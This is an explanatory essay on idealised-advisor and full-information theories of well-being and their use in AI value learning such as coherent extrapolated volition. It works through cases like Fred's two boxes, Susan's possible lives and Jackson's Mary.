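# How much an idealised advisor must know about human minds

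## What an idealised advisor is, and four ways of knowing a mind

An idealised advisor is a hypothetical better-informed, better-reasoning version of a person, or a mind acting for that person, whose advice shows what is good for them. Philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it. Since the 2000s, some AI safety researchers have proposed using a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, as the advisor. In either case the advisor must know a good deal about human minds, and "knowing a mind" can mean several different things.

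### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who faces two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B.

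Yudkowsky offers four ways of stating what went wrong, and they call for different knowledge. The first is that Fred was disappointed on opening box A and would have been happier with box B, which is a claim about his feelings. The second is a forecast that Fred will look back and wish for B if he gets A, but will be content if he gets B. The third is about the content of his wish. Fred wanted whichever box held the diamond, and named A only because he guessed it was there. The fourth is that he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. All four are true in the story, which is why the case feels easy, but in other cases one can be true while another is false. If Fred opens box B and finds that diamonds bore him, it is still true that he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was, but false that B made him happier.

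To see that Fred needs box B, an advisor must know where the diamond is, what Fred wants, and what he believes about the boxes. The belief is easy to overlook. Suppose Fred knows that the diamond is in B and asks for A because he likes the box. Then box A is the right one to give him, even though his request is the same.

*Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief task* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that put 18-month-old infants in almost this situation. An adult put an object in one of two boxes, and the object was then moved to the other box, either in front of her or while she was away. She came back and tried to open the empty box. Infants who had seen her watch the move tended to help her open it, while infants who had seen her miss the move tended to open the box with the object. This suggests that they were sensitive to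 her belief, but a later control weakens that interpretation. When the adult tried a third box that had always been empty, which her mistaken belief could not explain, infants still opened the box with the object. They may have been tracking only her goal. (Wenzel and colleagues also tried to replicate a related task and found evidence of belief-tracking only in adults.) A helper who knows the goal and the facts will often do the right thing without any view about the other person's beliefs. This works for Fred unless he wants box A for its own sake.

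AI coding agents run into Fred's problem in ordinary work. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, examined records of real sessions and judged about 47% of users' instructions incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents recognised the flaw and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. An incomplete instruction need not rest on a false belief, so the 47% overstates how often users are in Fred's position. But the paper's lead example is very close to his case. A user sees an error about a missing module, concludes that a software package is absent and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is installed, but the program is running in the wrong environment. On 390 constructed cases of this kind, models mostly gave better solutions when the prompt told them to infer the user's beliefs and background and use what they inferred. So an agent may be able to report what Fred believes if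 asked, and still hand him box A.

Developers at least state the principle. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, rejects "naive instruction-following" and asks them to care about people's "deep interests and intentions".

An advisor that reads Fred correctly must still choose how to help him. Yudkowsky's options include advising him to switch, letting him look inside, quietly moving the diamond into box A, and leaving him to his mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully. *MindHelper* (2026), a test for assistive robots, has the robot follow a fixed rule, which is to keep quiet about a false belief until the belief stops the person from finishing the task. A better rule would require knowing more about Fred, such as whether he would resent having the diamond moved secretly.

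### From Fred to a theory of the good

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson 2013) traces how philosophers get from cases like Fred's to an advisor. If what is good for someone is whatever they desire, then drinking a glass of bleach is good for a person who wants to drink it because they think it is water. Defining a person's good as what they would want for themselves if they knew all the relevant facts avoids this problem but raises a subtler one. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of them has none, because they already know the times. Likewise, a look inside the boxes is worth a lot to Fred but nothing to a Fred who knows where the diamond is. Several philosophers therefore ask what the informed version would recommend to the actual, uninformed person. Full-information theory, as the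 view based on this definition is called, often takes this form.

The change means that the advisor must be an improved Fred who also understands the unimproved Fred, including his ignorance and what he will do with the advice.

An ideal observer has a different role from an idealised advisor. It is a hypothetical all-knowing and impartial judge whose reactions settle what is morally right, an idea the philosopher Roderick Firth set out in 1952. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred wants to murder a man named Steve, and asks whether killing Steve would count as helping Fred, leaving aside that nobody should do it. Fred's advisor would address that question, but an ideal observer would have to consider Steve as well.

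In AI research, the advisor belongs to a wider programme called value learning, in which an AI system learns what people value from evidence about them, so that nobody has to write the values down in advance. The usual motivation is that human values are complex and hard to specify. Muehlhauser and Helm reached this conclusion in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) after surveying moral philosophy, the psychology of motivation and neuroeconomics, and they recommended theories of idealised preference as a promising basis for machine ethics. Yudkowsky warns that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a designer who copied ten of them into an AI without error would leave it indifferent to all the others.

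### Four ways of knowing Fred

Behavioural knowledge is being able to predict what a person will say or do in given circumstances. An advisor with this knowledge can predict that Fred will ask for box A, and that he will change his request if he is told that the diamond is in B. In the simple story, the advice may require nothing more. But Fred can be told something without coming to know it. Yudkowsky imagines a stubborn Fred who refuses even to consider that the diamond might be in B, and who would still be indignant to find A empty. The correct prediction is that this Fred will still say "box A" when told the truth.

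Knowledge of mechanism is knowledge of the processes in a person's brain or mind that produce their behaviour. Predictions can be quite accurate without it. Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) report in *Not Even Wrong* that the data covered more than 10 million trials from about 60,000 participants in 160 tasks, and that Centaur outperformed every specialised model of a single task. They object to treating such success as an explanation of cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested this objection on a two-step choice task that is important to the case for Centaur. Other language models, with no training on the task and only a retrieved description of its structure, fitted human behaviour about as well in some comparisons. Very different processes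 can produce the same answers, so a good fit is weak evidence about which processes people use.

An advisor that only wants to help Fred, and has no interest in explaining him, still has a reason to care how he makes decisions. It needs to know what Fred would choose if he knew more, or had thought for another ten years, and nobody has observed that choice. A predictor fitted to the actual, uninformed Fred has no record of such choices to draw on. If the way it reaches its predictions resembles, to some degree, how Fred really decides, that would be a reason to trust it.

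Suppose the advisor knows the whole physical mechanism of a person's mind. In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and the causal dependences among those facts, and asked how to work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. The same problem arises with Fred. The physical facts show his arm reaching for box A, which fits both a Fred who wants the diamond and thinks it is in A and a Fred who dreads the diamond and thinks it is in B. Only one of these Freds has made a mistake and should switch boxes.

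The advisor here lacks knowledge of attitudes, meaning what a person believes, wants and values. Lewis assumed that the physical facts settle the attitudes, so far as anything does, but the interpreter needs general principles about persons to get from those facts to the attitudes. Lewis lists six such principles, and a scan of Fred's brain, however detailed, does not supply them. Under his Principle of Charity, the interpreter ascribes to Karl the beliefs that Karl's evidence would lead a reasonable person to hold, including mistaken ones. Under his Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl must give him good reasons for what he does. If somebody assured Fred that the diamond was in A, and nothing in his history would make him fear diamonds, the first reading fits these principles better.

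Robert Nozick raised the possibility that a sufficiently good predictor could do without beliefs and desires, using a story about Martians who predict human affairs from physics alone. Daniel Dennett answered him in a passage of *True Believers* that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces. Dennett's Martians can predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order 500 shares, and each vibration of his vocal cords. But if they do not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, Dennett argues, they have missed a real pattern. Likewise, they could predict the exact sound of Fred saying "box A" without seeing that pointing at the box would have made the same request. Philosophers dispute whether the Martians lack a fact or only a convenient shorthand. For an advisor the gap is serious on either view, because a complete forecast of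 Fred's movements after he receives each box does not by itself rank the outcomes. The advisor also needs a way to tell which movements express satisfaction, and with what.

Someone can also know a person's attitudes while knowing almost nothing about the mechanism behind them. Dennett imagines an ordinary human overhearing a telephone call in which a husband says he is bringing his boss home and his wife asks him to buy wine. The listener correctly predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle of wine, without working out anything about the traffic or anybody's neurons. Most people who give Fred good advice will likewise know his attitudes but almost nothing about the mechanism.

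Phenomenal knowledge is knowing what an experience is like for the person who has it. An advisor could know that Fred wants the diamond, that he thinks it is in A, and that an empty box will disappoint him, without knowing what disappointment feels like. This hardly matters for the choice between the boxes, but it starts to matter if the advisor considers letting Fred open the empty box as a lesson, since it must then weigh how bad the disappointment would be against the value of the lesson. Some philosophers require this knowledge from the start. John Rawls, in a definition that Muehlhauser and Williamson quote, has people choose a plan of life in light of "what it would be like to carry out these plans".

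### Defining the good and finding it out

No one has all of this knowledge about anybody. How much that matters depends on what the advisor is for. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that philosophers who appeal to an ideal advisor are usually trying to define what it is for something to be good for a person. Their advisor can be fictional. If Fred's good consists in what a fully informed Fred would advise, that is true even though no such Fred will ever exist and nobody can work out the advice. But the definition has to give a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case, however strange.

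Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on what humanity would agree it wanted if people knew more and thought better. CEV uses the advisor to find out what that is, so an AI has to obtain its knowledge of human minds from actual people. But the answers can be approximate. Muehlhauser and Williamson ask only for reasonable accuracy, enough to decide what sort of superintelligence to create.

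An objection that defeats one of these projects may therefore not defeat the other. The philosopher David Sobel argued that no single viewpoint can properly compare all the lives a person might lead. If he is right, a definition that relies on such a viewpoint may fail outright, while a practical procedure may lose only some accuracy. The difficulty of reading a brain, by contrast, is a problem for a procedure but not for a definition. Lewis draws a similar distinction when he describes his all-knowing interpreter as a way of dramatising how some facts determine others. A real interpreter has less information and a limited memory, and does not try to know everything.

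The two projects are connected, because an engineer needs a definition that can be approximated. In a reply to Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay, Yudkowsky compares the problem to programming a computer to play chess. A programmer can do nothing with "make wise moves", but can use a definition of the best move in terms of a search through every continuation. That search is far too large to compute, but it gives the programmer a target for a more practical method. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses one idea for both projects. On this account, what is right, for a given person at a given moment, is the result of extrapolating that person's mind. Nobody can run the full extrapolation, but an AI could gain evidence about the result by approximating it on a good model of the person.

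An advisor's model of a person can be approximate, but some errors matter more than others. An advisor that is slightly unsure how much Fred likes diamonds will usually still give him the right box. But if it mistakes his guess about the boxes for a preference for box A, it will give him the wrong one every time, and measuring his reaches for box A more precisely will only make it more confident.

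### Idealising a person and extrapolating one

"A better-informed Fred" is ambiguous. Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish an idealised agent from an extrapolated agent. An idealised agent is the person with certain perfections stipulated, such as infinite speed of thought or knowledge of every logical truth. An extrapolated agent is the person as they would be after particular changes or experiences. It must result from a specified process that starts from the actual person, but it need not be perfect in any respect. CEV and some of the philosophical theories use extrapolation.

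In small cases the difference does not matter. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade. Whoever brings the lemonade has imagined what the friend would want if they knew what was in the refrigerator, and it makes no difference whether the friend is simply assumed to know this or finds out by looking.

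How Fred is idealised matters a great deal when Yudkowsky makes him a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what this Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to be. We can stipulate a Fred who knows everything, but that doesn't tell us what such a being would still care about, or why its opinion should count as Fred's. Extrapolation keeps the connection to Fred by following him through an education, which Yudkowsky expects would take years. He also expects that different possible histories of the same Fred would end with different code. So the advisor has to know how Fred changes, including which arguments would persuade him and what he would come to reject. This is either knowledge of mechanism or behavioural knowledge about circumstances that have never occurred.

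The advisor faces the same demand in the murder of Steve, although Fred is missing no fact about the outside world. Fred says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. Yudkowsky supposes that an advisor looks inside Fred's mind and finds that Fred simply hates Steve and made up the justification afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. When the advisor extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, that Fred rejects the plan and is horrified by it. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is no part of Fred's volition. An advisor relying on what Fred says about himself would have had no reason to think so.

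In the same reply to Muehlhauser and Williamson, Yudkowsky doubts that either idealisation or extrapolation, as they define them, is enough. An accurate predictive model of the person with the glass will predict that they drink the bleach. To get good advice from it, the AI has to separate what the person values from what they believe, replace the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and rerun the decision. But an accurate model of a human decision-maker would be messy, and Yudkowsky expects extracting a coherent set of values from it to take more than inserting facts or running the model forward in time.

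## Full-information theories and the problem of comparing possible lives

Fred's advisor only had to know about one diamond, but an advisor on how Fred should live has to compare whole lives, almost all of which he will never lead. A complete list of everything that would happen in each life might be enough, or the advisor might also have to know what it would be like for Fred to live it. Full-information theories differ on which of these they require, and the difference can depend on a single adverb in a theory's wording.

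### What the informed self has to know

The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he considers the suggestion that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course of conduct open to him. Sidgwick adds that, besides knowing these facts, the man must have "adequately realised in imagination" what he foresees. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes another passage in which Sidgwick asks for a forecast that is "emotional as well as intellectual".

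John Rawls (1971) asks people to consider what it would be like to carry out a plan of life, with all the relevant facts available to them. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counts desires as rational if they survive a process in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind. Brandt limits this information to what the science of the person's own day accepts, together with publicly available evidence and logic, so the informed self can still be wrong about anything that nobody has yet discovered.

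John Harsanyi (1982) mentions only facts. In the definition that Muehlhauser and Williamson quote, the person has all the relevant factual information, reasons with the greatest possible care, and is in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Two of these conditions concern how the person thinks, and the remaining one does not mention imagination or experience. (If what a life is like is itself a fact about it, Harsanyi may be asking for as much as Sidgwick after all.)

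For Peter Railton (1986), a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of errors in reasoning. According to Campbell's *Phenomenal Well-Being* (2006), this information covers the laws of nature, the person's history, his physical and psychological makeup, and every possibility open to him. The vividness requirement has the same role as imagination in Sidgwick's account. Someone can know that a job involves two hundred nights a year away from home without having a real sense of what living in hotel rooms would be like.

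An advisor can have one of these two kinds of knowledge and lack much of the other. Sobel points out that, in related accounts of value and reasons, Bernard Williams requires only that the agent have no false beliefs, while David Lewis requires perfectly accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every true proposition. On Lewis's version, an advisor could be ignorant of most of chemistry and still qualify, as long as it could imagine each option exactly as it would be.

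How much the informed self should know depends on why anyone would consult it. David Enoch (2005) challenged full-information theorists on this point. We replace a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, its reading would always be right, and we would have no reason to improve it. Likewise, Enoch argued, someone who thinks that desires make things good has no reason to improve the desires, unless they secretly believe in a good that the desires are supposed to track.

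Sobel replies that the independent fact to get right is what the option would be like, not whether it is good. Suppose he has no desire to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. His present indifference is a response to pineapple as he falsely imagines it. He holds that a desire is "genuinely" for something only if it is formed with an accurate impression of that thing. This rationale seems free of any hidden appeal to an independent good, and it explains why the informed self needs vividness. But Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot supply the accurate impression, so an advisor who knew every fact about pineapple but had no idea how it tastes would not be worth consulting about it.

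### Why the informed self gives advice

A person's informed self may make choices that don't suit the person, because knowledge changes what someone needs and enjoys. It did so for the film-goer, whose informed self already knew the session times. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the case of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving complicated theorems. That self would like to spend the evening on a hard problem, but the labourer would get nothing out of it.

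Railton therefore makes the informed self an advisor. Campbell calls the actual person A and the informed one A+, and the question is what A+ would want A to want. A+ can love theorems and still see that they would not benefit A.

This helps only if A+ is trying to do what is good for A, which nothing so far guarantees. Shemmer observes that if John wishes his neighbour would clean their shared path more often, his wish is evidence of his own goals, not of what is good for the neighbour. If an informed self wanted leisure for itself and hard labour for its actual counterpart, its wishes would be just as poor a guide to the counterpart's good, or a worse one. We could stipulate that the advisor has good will, but having good will towards someone means aiming at their well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. A designer who only wants to find out what is good for people could accept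 this circularity and build an advisor that cares about them, but would then have to specify what caring about them consists in.

Shemmer tries a weaker requirement. The advice must be reasonable, and someone the actual person has good reason to trust must be able, at least in principle, to see why the actual person should accept it. Suppose the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that its information permits but does not require, and wants the actual self to convert as well. If converting would be unreasonable for the actual self, the informed self cannot justifiably want it to convert. Shemmer thinks this is the only coherent reading of Railton's view, but that its results clash with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

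### Advisors of different ages

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable, and Muehlhauser and Williamson find four objections in the paper. One is that there are too many possible advisors. People care about different things at different ages, and these differences may remain even when they are fully informed. Campbell imagines a 50-year-old, Susan, and asks whether to idealise her as she is now, as she was at 20 or as she was at 5. We might prefer the Susan who has a whole life's experience, but the actual Susan could spend her remaining years in many different ways, so there are many such Susans.

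Choosing a single moment does not quite solve this. The philosopher David Velleman, whom Campbell quotes, noted that no actual person could know everything. Imagining Susan knowing everything means imagining her with an altered mind, and different alterations might leave her with different desires.

One could declare a particular Susan authoritative, but Muehlhauser and Williamson think any such choice looks ad hoc. One could claim that all the informed Susans would agree, but that needs an argument. Muehlhauser and Williamson propose combining their views in a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI simulates versions of Susan extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and gives some of them seats. The members vote on what the actual Susan should do and trade with one another.

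Suppose Susan must choose between life as a touring musician (A) and life as a village doctor (B), and three of her possible selves rate each life out of ten.

| Member | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Self 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Self 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 17 |

If the parliament adds up the ratings, A wins by 18 to 17. If it gains a fourth self who developed much as Self 2 did and also rates A 3 and B 8, B wins by 25 to 21. Adding a member has changed the verdict, even though Susan and her possible futures are the same.

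Doubling Self 2's ratings, to 6 and 16, has the same effect as adding its twin as a member, and the totals are again 21 and 25. So a designer who adds ratings has to decide how much each self's ratings count, either by choosing the members or by choosing the scale. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that it is unclear how to compare the numbers that one person would assign at different times. This is the problem of comparing different people, but within a single life. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, notes that Allan Gibbard traces the parallel back to the nineteenth century and to Sidgwick.

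Counting votes instead of adding ratings removes the need for a common scale, but the result still depends on who the members are. With three members A wins by two votes to one, and with four there is a tie. If members can trade votes, the strength of their preferences can also affect the result, still without putting two selves on one scale. Self 3 barely prefers A, while Self 2 strongly prefers B. If the parliament must also decide where Susan lives, and Self 3 cares a good deal about that, the two could exchange votes and B would win. But the verdict on A and B then depends on what else the parliament has to decide.

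Yudkowsky, replying to the essay, denied that there could be too many voices and said that the only limit was how many the available hardware could model. More voices help if there is a right population of Susans to sample from. But Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that if most of the ways she could develop end in insanity, a random draw would produce a mostly insane parliament. A larger draw would not improve it. Someone has to decide which developments count, and an AI could model every possible Susan perfectly without knowing the answer.

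The parliament therefore looks too dependent on arbitrary choices to define Susan's good, but it is more attractive as evidence about her good. Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted. That seems right, particularly where the verdict stayed the same through many changes of membership.

### Living every life without remembering the others

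Two more of Sobel's objections concern how an advisor could come to know the lives it compares. Both depend on the premise that a person must experience some lives to evaluate them properly. Suppose, then, that the advisor lives all of Susan's possible lives one after another. Sobel's example is the first kiss. An advisor who has already lived through many first kisses can no longer experience one as a person who had never kissed anyone would. Campbell uses a public event as an example. If every life includes 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination would have its real effect only the first time.

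Sobel suggests amnesia as a remedy. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on until it has lived them all. Then every memory returns and the advisor compares the lives.

The problem arises when the advisor's memories return. Suppose that in one life Susan enters a convent and finds great peace there, and in another she becomes convinced that the convent's religion is false. Amnesia keeps the arguments that persuaded her in the second life from affecting her peace while she lives the first. But the advisor compares the lives after the amnesia has ended, remembers the peace together with those arguments, and may now see it as a comfortable mistake. Sobel objects that suddenly recalling a life from such a different point of view may be so unlike living it that the advisor cannot judge it adequately.

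Campbell thinks the procedure can work if the advisor has a more limited task. His advisor becomes completely absorbed in a life, as a dreamer does in a dream, and on waking recalls how each moment felt at the time. It then judges which of two lives was more satisfying, and can relive them as often as it likes. A life scores two points for winning a comparison and one for a comparison too close to call. If X and Y are too close to call, and so are Y and Z, but X is clearly better than Z, then X scores three, Y two and Z one. The advisor can therefore rank all three lives even though it could not separate X from Y or Y from Z. Campbell expects any competent advisor to reach roughly the same ranking, because how satisfying an experience was is a fact about that experience. This agreement would also remove the problem of too many voices.

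But Campbell's advisor answers a different question, which is how good a life feels from the inside. Campbell says explicitly that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that most people's informed selves would hopefully not want that life for them. Only someone who thought nothing else contributed to a person's good could use the advisor's ranking as advice about how to live, and full-information theories were attractive partly because they let people care about other things.

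The parliament avoids the amnesia problem because each member lives only one life, so nobody has to forget anything. But on Sobel's premise, this also means that nobody has the experience to compare all the lives. If Self 2 in the table has been a village doctor, its 8 for B comes from experience, but its 3 for A is a guess about touring. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that members may misjudge parts of their own lives for this reason. A practical procedure could tolerate such mistakes if the members knew enough between them.

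Yudkowsky questions the assumption behind this procedure, that the right judgement of a life is the one a person would make after leading it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he does not want an AI to treat the craving he would then have as a reason to give him heroin. He proposes that the advisor judge the future experience by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he has yet to acquire.

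Sidgwick had the same worry. He notes that some kinds of conduct alter people's desires until they want their lesser good more than their greater, and that a person might live and die in that condition like "a contented pig". For this reason he defines a man's good by what he would desire *now* if he imagined the consequences. On this definition, the addict's craving is one of the consequences the man foresees, and he judges it by the desires he has before the addiction.

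The heroin case shows that living a life is not sufficient for judging it well, but it may still be necessary, since a person who had never felt a craving might also misjudge how bad addiction is. The reply is also hard to limit to cases like heroin, because someone who has never tried pineapple, and would love it, has no present desire for the taste either. Pineapple and heroin both pass the test of what a person would want after trying them, so the advisor needs another reason to heed one later self and not the other. The person's present values may provide that reason, since most people are glad to acquire new tastes and dread addiction. They help less with parenthood or religious conversion, where a person may not know beforehand whether to welcome the change. Yudkowsky grants that he has shifted the difficulty without resolving it. His advisor must care about a person's future selves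 without simply adopting their urges, and he does not say how to build such an advisor.

The reply also raises a problem for the parliament. An addicted self with a seat would vote for heroin and presumably bargain hard for it. To exclude that self or discount its vote, the designer would have to consult Susan's present values before the members met.

### Madness, and advice to die

Sobel's third objection is that the amnesia procedure might drive the advisor insane. An advisor who woke to the memories of thousands of incompatible lives might be unable to advise anyone. The natural response is to stipulate that the advisor is sane, as well as fully informed and perfectly rational. Sobel replies that there may be no such advisor, because anyone who could withstand the procedure might be too unlike Susan to speak for her.

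Some readers find this too literal, since the advisor in a definition is a device and need not have human frailties. But each frailty removed by stipulation makes the advisor less like Susan. Yudkowsky's advisor does not have to survive any procedure, because it surveys an abstract model of the lives Susan might lead and forgets nothing. Yudkowsky admits he has no good idea how such an advisor could care about conscious experiences without being conscious itself.

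The last of the four objections is that the advisor might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that such advice could sometimes be correct, but the objection is that the advisor's judgment may be biased. An advisor with perfect knowledge and reasoning might view life with Susan's ordinary mind the way she would view her own prospects after severe brain damage. She might find it unbearable because she would have lost so much, even though a person living in that condition could have a life well worth living. Muehlhauser and Williamson doubt that the parliament helps here, since its members might all share this bias.

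Yudkowsky links the bias to the behavioural economics finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and feel losses roughly 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. If the advisor's own life scores 100, Susan's scores 40 and losses count double, the advisor registers her life as minus 120. From a starting point of 30, the same life would register as a gain of 10. Loss aversion alone does not favour death, because death, at 0 on the scale, would be a loss of 100 and register as minus 200. The advisor would judge death better for Susan only if it scored her life as a loss from its own position but treated death as neutral.

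An advisor that made this mistake would have inconsistent standards. Yudkowsky observes that experimenters can already lead people with position-relative evaluations into circular preferences, so anyone constructing a coherent set of values from a human mind would have to convert those evaluations into evaluations of outcomes anyway. The advisor would also keep an accurate model of the actual Susan, so it could predict that she would experience a modest improvement as a large and joyful gain, however small it looked to the advisor. This is a good answer to the bias Sobel describes. It requires the advisor to know how Susan's life feels to her, as well as how the advisor would feel about living it.

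### Whether one person could take in every perspective

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) explains the appeal of connecting a person's good with their own motivations. If a person's good did not depend on something in them, it would be hard to see why they should take an interest in it. It is also tempting to think that people judge their good better when they know more. Full-information theories try to respect both thoughts, but learning everything might change someone's motivations so much that the connection with their good no longer holds.

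Some of Loeb's objections are practical. Learning all that the theory requires could take many lifetimes. A person who reviews the same information repeatedly, as Brandt's process requires, may become bored, bitter or indifferent, so the verdict could depend on the number of repetitions. Campbell answers that amnesia makes each repetition like the first, which protects his own model but not Brandt's, in which the person is supposed to remember. Loeb does not think that restricting the information to the science of the person's day would help, because what is good for someone would then vary implausibly with the state of science.

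Connie Rosati's first argument concerns the advisor's authority. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates it with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand the discomfort this causes, her advisor must be able to empathise with the friends. If she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what her empathetic advisor wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover wants them to. She could say that the fully informed person is "not really her", a phrase Shemmer takes from Rosati.

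Sobel answers the general worry about alien advice with the example of visitors to a town who ask locals which restaurants are good. It would be strange for visitors to refuse to ask because the desires they would form in response were threateningly alien. They are already connected to a restaurant by the fact that they would like it if they tried it. The reply works well for restaurants and pineapple, which people judge by their own tastes. It is weaker for the woman without empathy, because the advice depends on a capacity that she lacks and her advisor has had to acquire.

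According to Shemmer, Rosati allows that the informed self's reactions can have authority even if it is not the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that led us to seek a better-informed view. But she adds that the changes needed to inform someone fully might also give them traits we would find repugnant, and that we would have no reason to follow the reactions of a person with those traits.

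She also argues that the theory ties a person too closely to their current motivations, since people's ideals about what sort of person to be can conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting these ideals among the motivations. Someone who lacks empathy would then have a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic advisor if she wishes she had more empathy, but not if she doesn't mind lacking it.

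Rosati's second argument is that the advisor may be impossible. As Norlin explains, Rosati contrasts comparing lives with comparing ice cream. A person can taste licorice ice cream and then peach and say which is better, because eating licorice does not change their tastes. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each cultivate or stifle the sensibilities needed to appreciate the other. An advisor able to appreciate both fully would have to be so "chameleon-like" that it had no personality of its own from which to prefer either. Shemmer thinks this kind of argument works against the standard version of the theory. Norlin is less convinced, and says Rosati shows only that trying to imagine the advisor leads to vexing problems.

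Campbell concedes that nobody could feel a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it at once. But nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry at once either, and people compare them by memory. He is right that comparison does not require simultaneous appreciation, but it does require someone to remember the experiences. He considers an advisor who is obtuse whenever it is awake. The obtuseness disappears while the advisor lives another life and returns each time the advisor wakes to make the comparison. Campbell suggests that experiencing so many perspectives would gradually make the advisor less obtuse.

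That may well be true, but it raises the question of authority again. If the advisor keeps the obtuse person's character, it will undervalue the sympathetic life when remembering it. If it loses that character, it can do justice to both lives, but then the obtuse person can ask why its preferences should count as theirs. Campbell avoids this problem because his advisor only reports how satisfying each life was. Railton's advisor has to want something on the person's behalf, which requires a character. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes Sobel making the same point about people in general, that the limitations the theory idealises away help to shape our capacity to value things as we do.

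Murphy responds by dropping the appeal to idealised information and going back to what people actually desire. This solves the problem of the impossible advisor, but the glass of bleach then has to be dealt with in some other way. Norlin suggests a smaller retreat, in which "full information" means everything the person is *capable* of knowing rather than everything there is to know. Rosati might accept the theory in that form. Sobel wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts remained the most plausible available, despite his own objections and others he had not answered.

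On Norlin's version, an advisor could still tell Fred which box to open, and Susan whether she would enjoy touring, because neither would have to become someone else to understand the answer. But the advisor might be unable to help someone choose between two lives if living either would leave that person unable to appreciate the other.

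## Whether an advisor must know what experiences are like

Susan's possible lives were hard to compare mostly because of the premise that an advisor must know what a life is like to judge it well. Without that premise, the advisor would need only a complete description of each life, and would not have to live it, forget it, or acquire a character able to appreciate it. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1970s about whether such a description would leave anything out.

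### The bat and the colour scientist

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Thomas Nagel chose an animal that presumably has experiences but finds its way by echolocation, a sense humans lack. A zoologist can learn how a bat makes its cries and how its brain uses the echoes to locate an insect. Anyone can imagine flying about at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic, but Nagel pointed out that this shows only how it would be for a human to behave like a bat, not what being a bat is like for the bat.

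Frank Jackson (1982, 1986) ruled out the reply that the zoologist just needs more zoology by supposing that science is complete. His character Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned all of physics, chemistry and neurophysiology from books and a black-and-white television. She knows the causes and effects of every brain state involved in seeing colour. When she leaves the room and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew every physical fact, Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

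In *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, Alter separates two claims in this argument. The first is that Mary could not have deduced what seeing red is like from the physical facts, however well she reasoned. The second is that any fact she could not deduce from them must be non-physical. Many philosophers accept only the first. Jackson later gave up the argument, and he explains why in two papers in the collection *There's Something About Mary*. For an advisor, the claim about deduction matters more than the dispute over physicalism, because it concerns what someone with perfect scientific knowledge could work out.

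### An advisor who has never felt pain

Suppose an advisor knows all of neuroscience but has never felt pain, and a patient asks it whether to have a painful operation that would let her walk without a stick. The advisor knows which nerves will fire, how much the patient would pay to make the pain stop, and what she will say about the operation a year later. What the advisor lacks depends on what Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, gained when she left her black-and-white room and saw colour for the first time.

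If Mary learned a new fact when she first saw red, as Jackson originally thought, then the advisor is missing a fact about the patient, just as Mary in her room did not know what seeing red was like for other people. A more detailed brain scan would not supply that fact. If pain is bad because of how it feels, the advice ought to take that fact into account, and a full-information theorist could not call the advisor fully informed.

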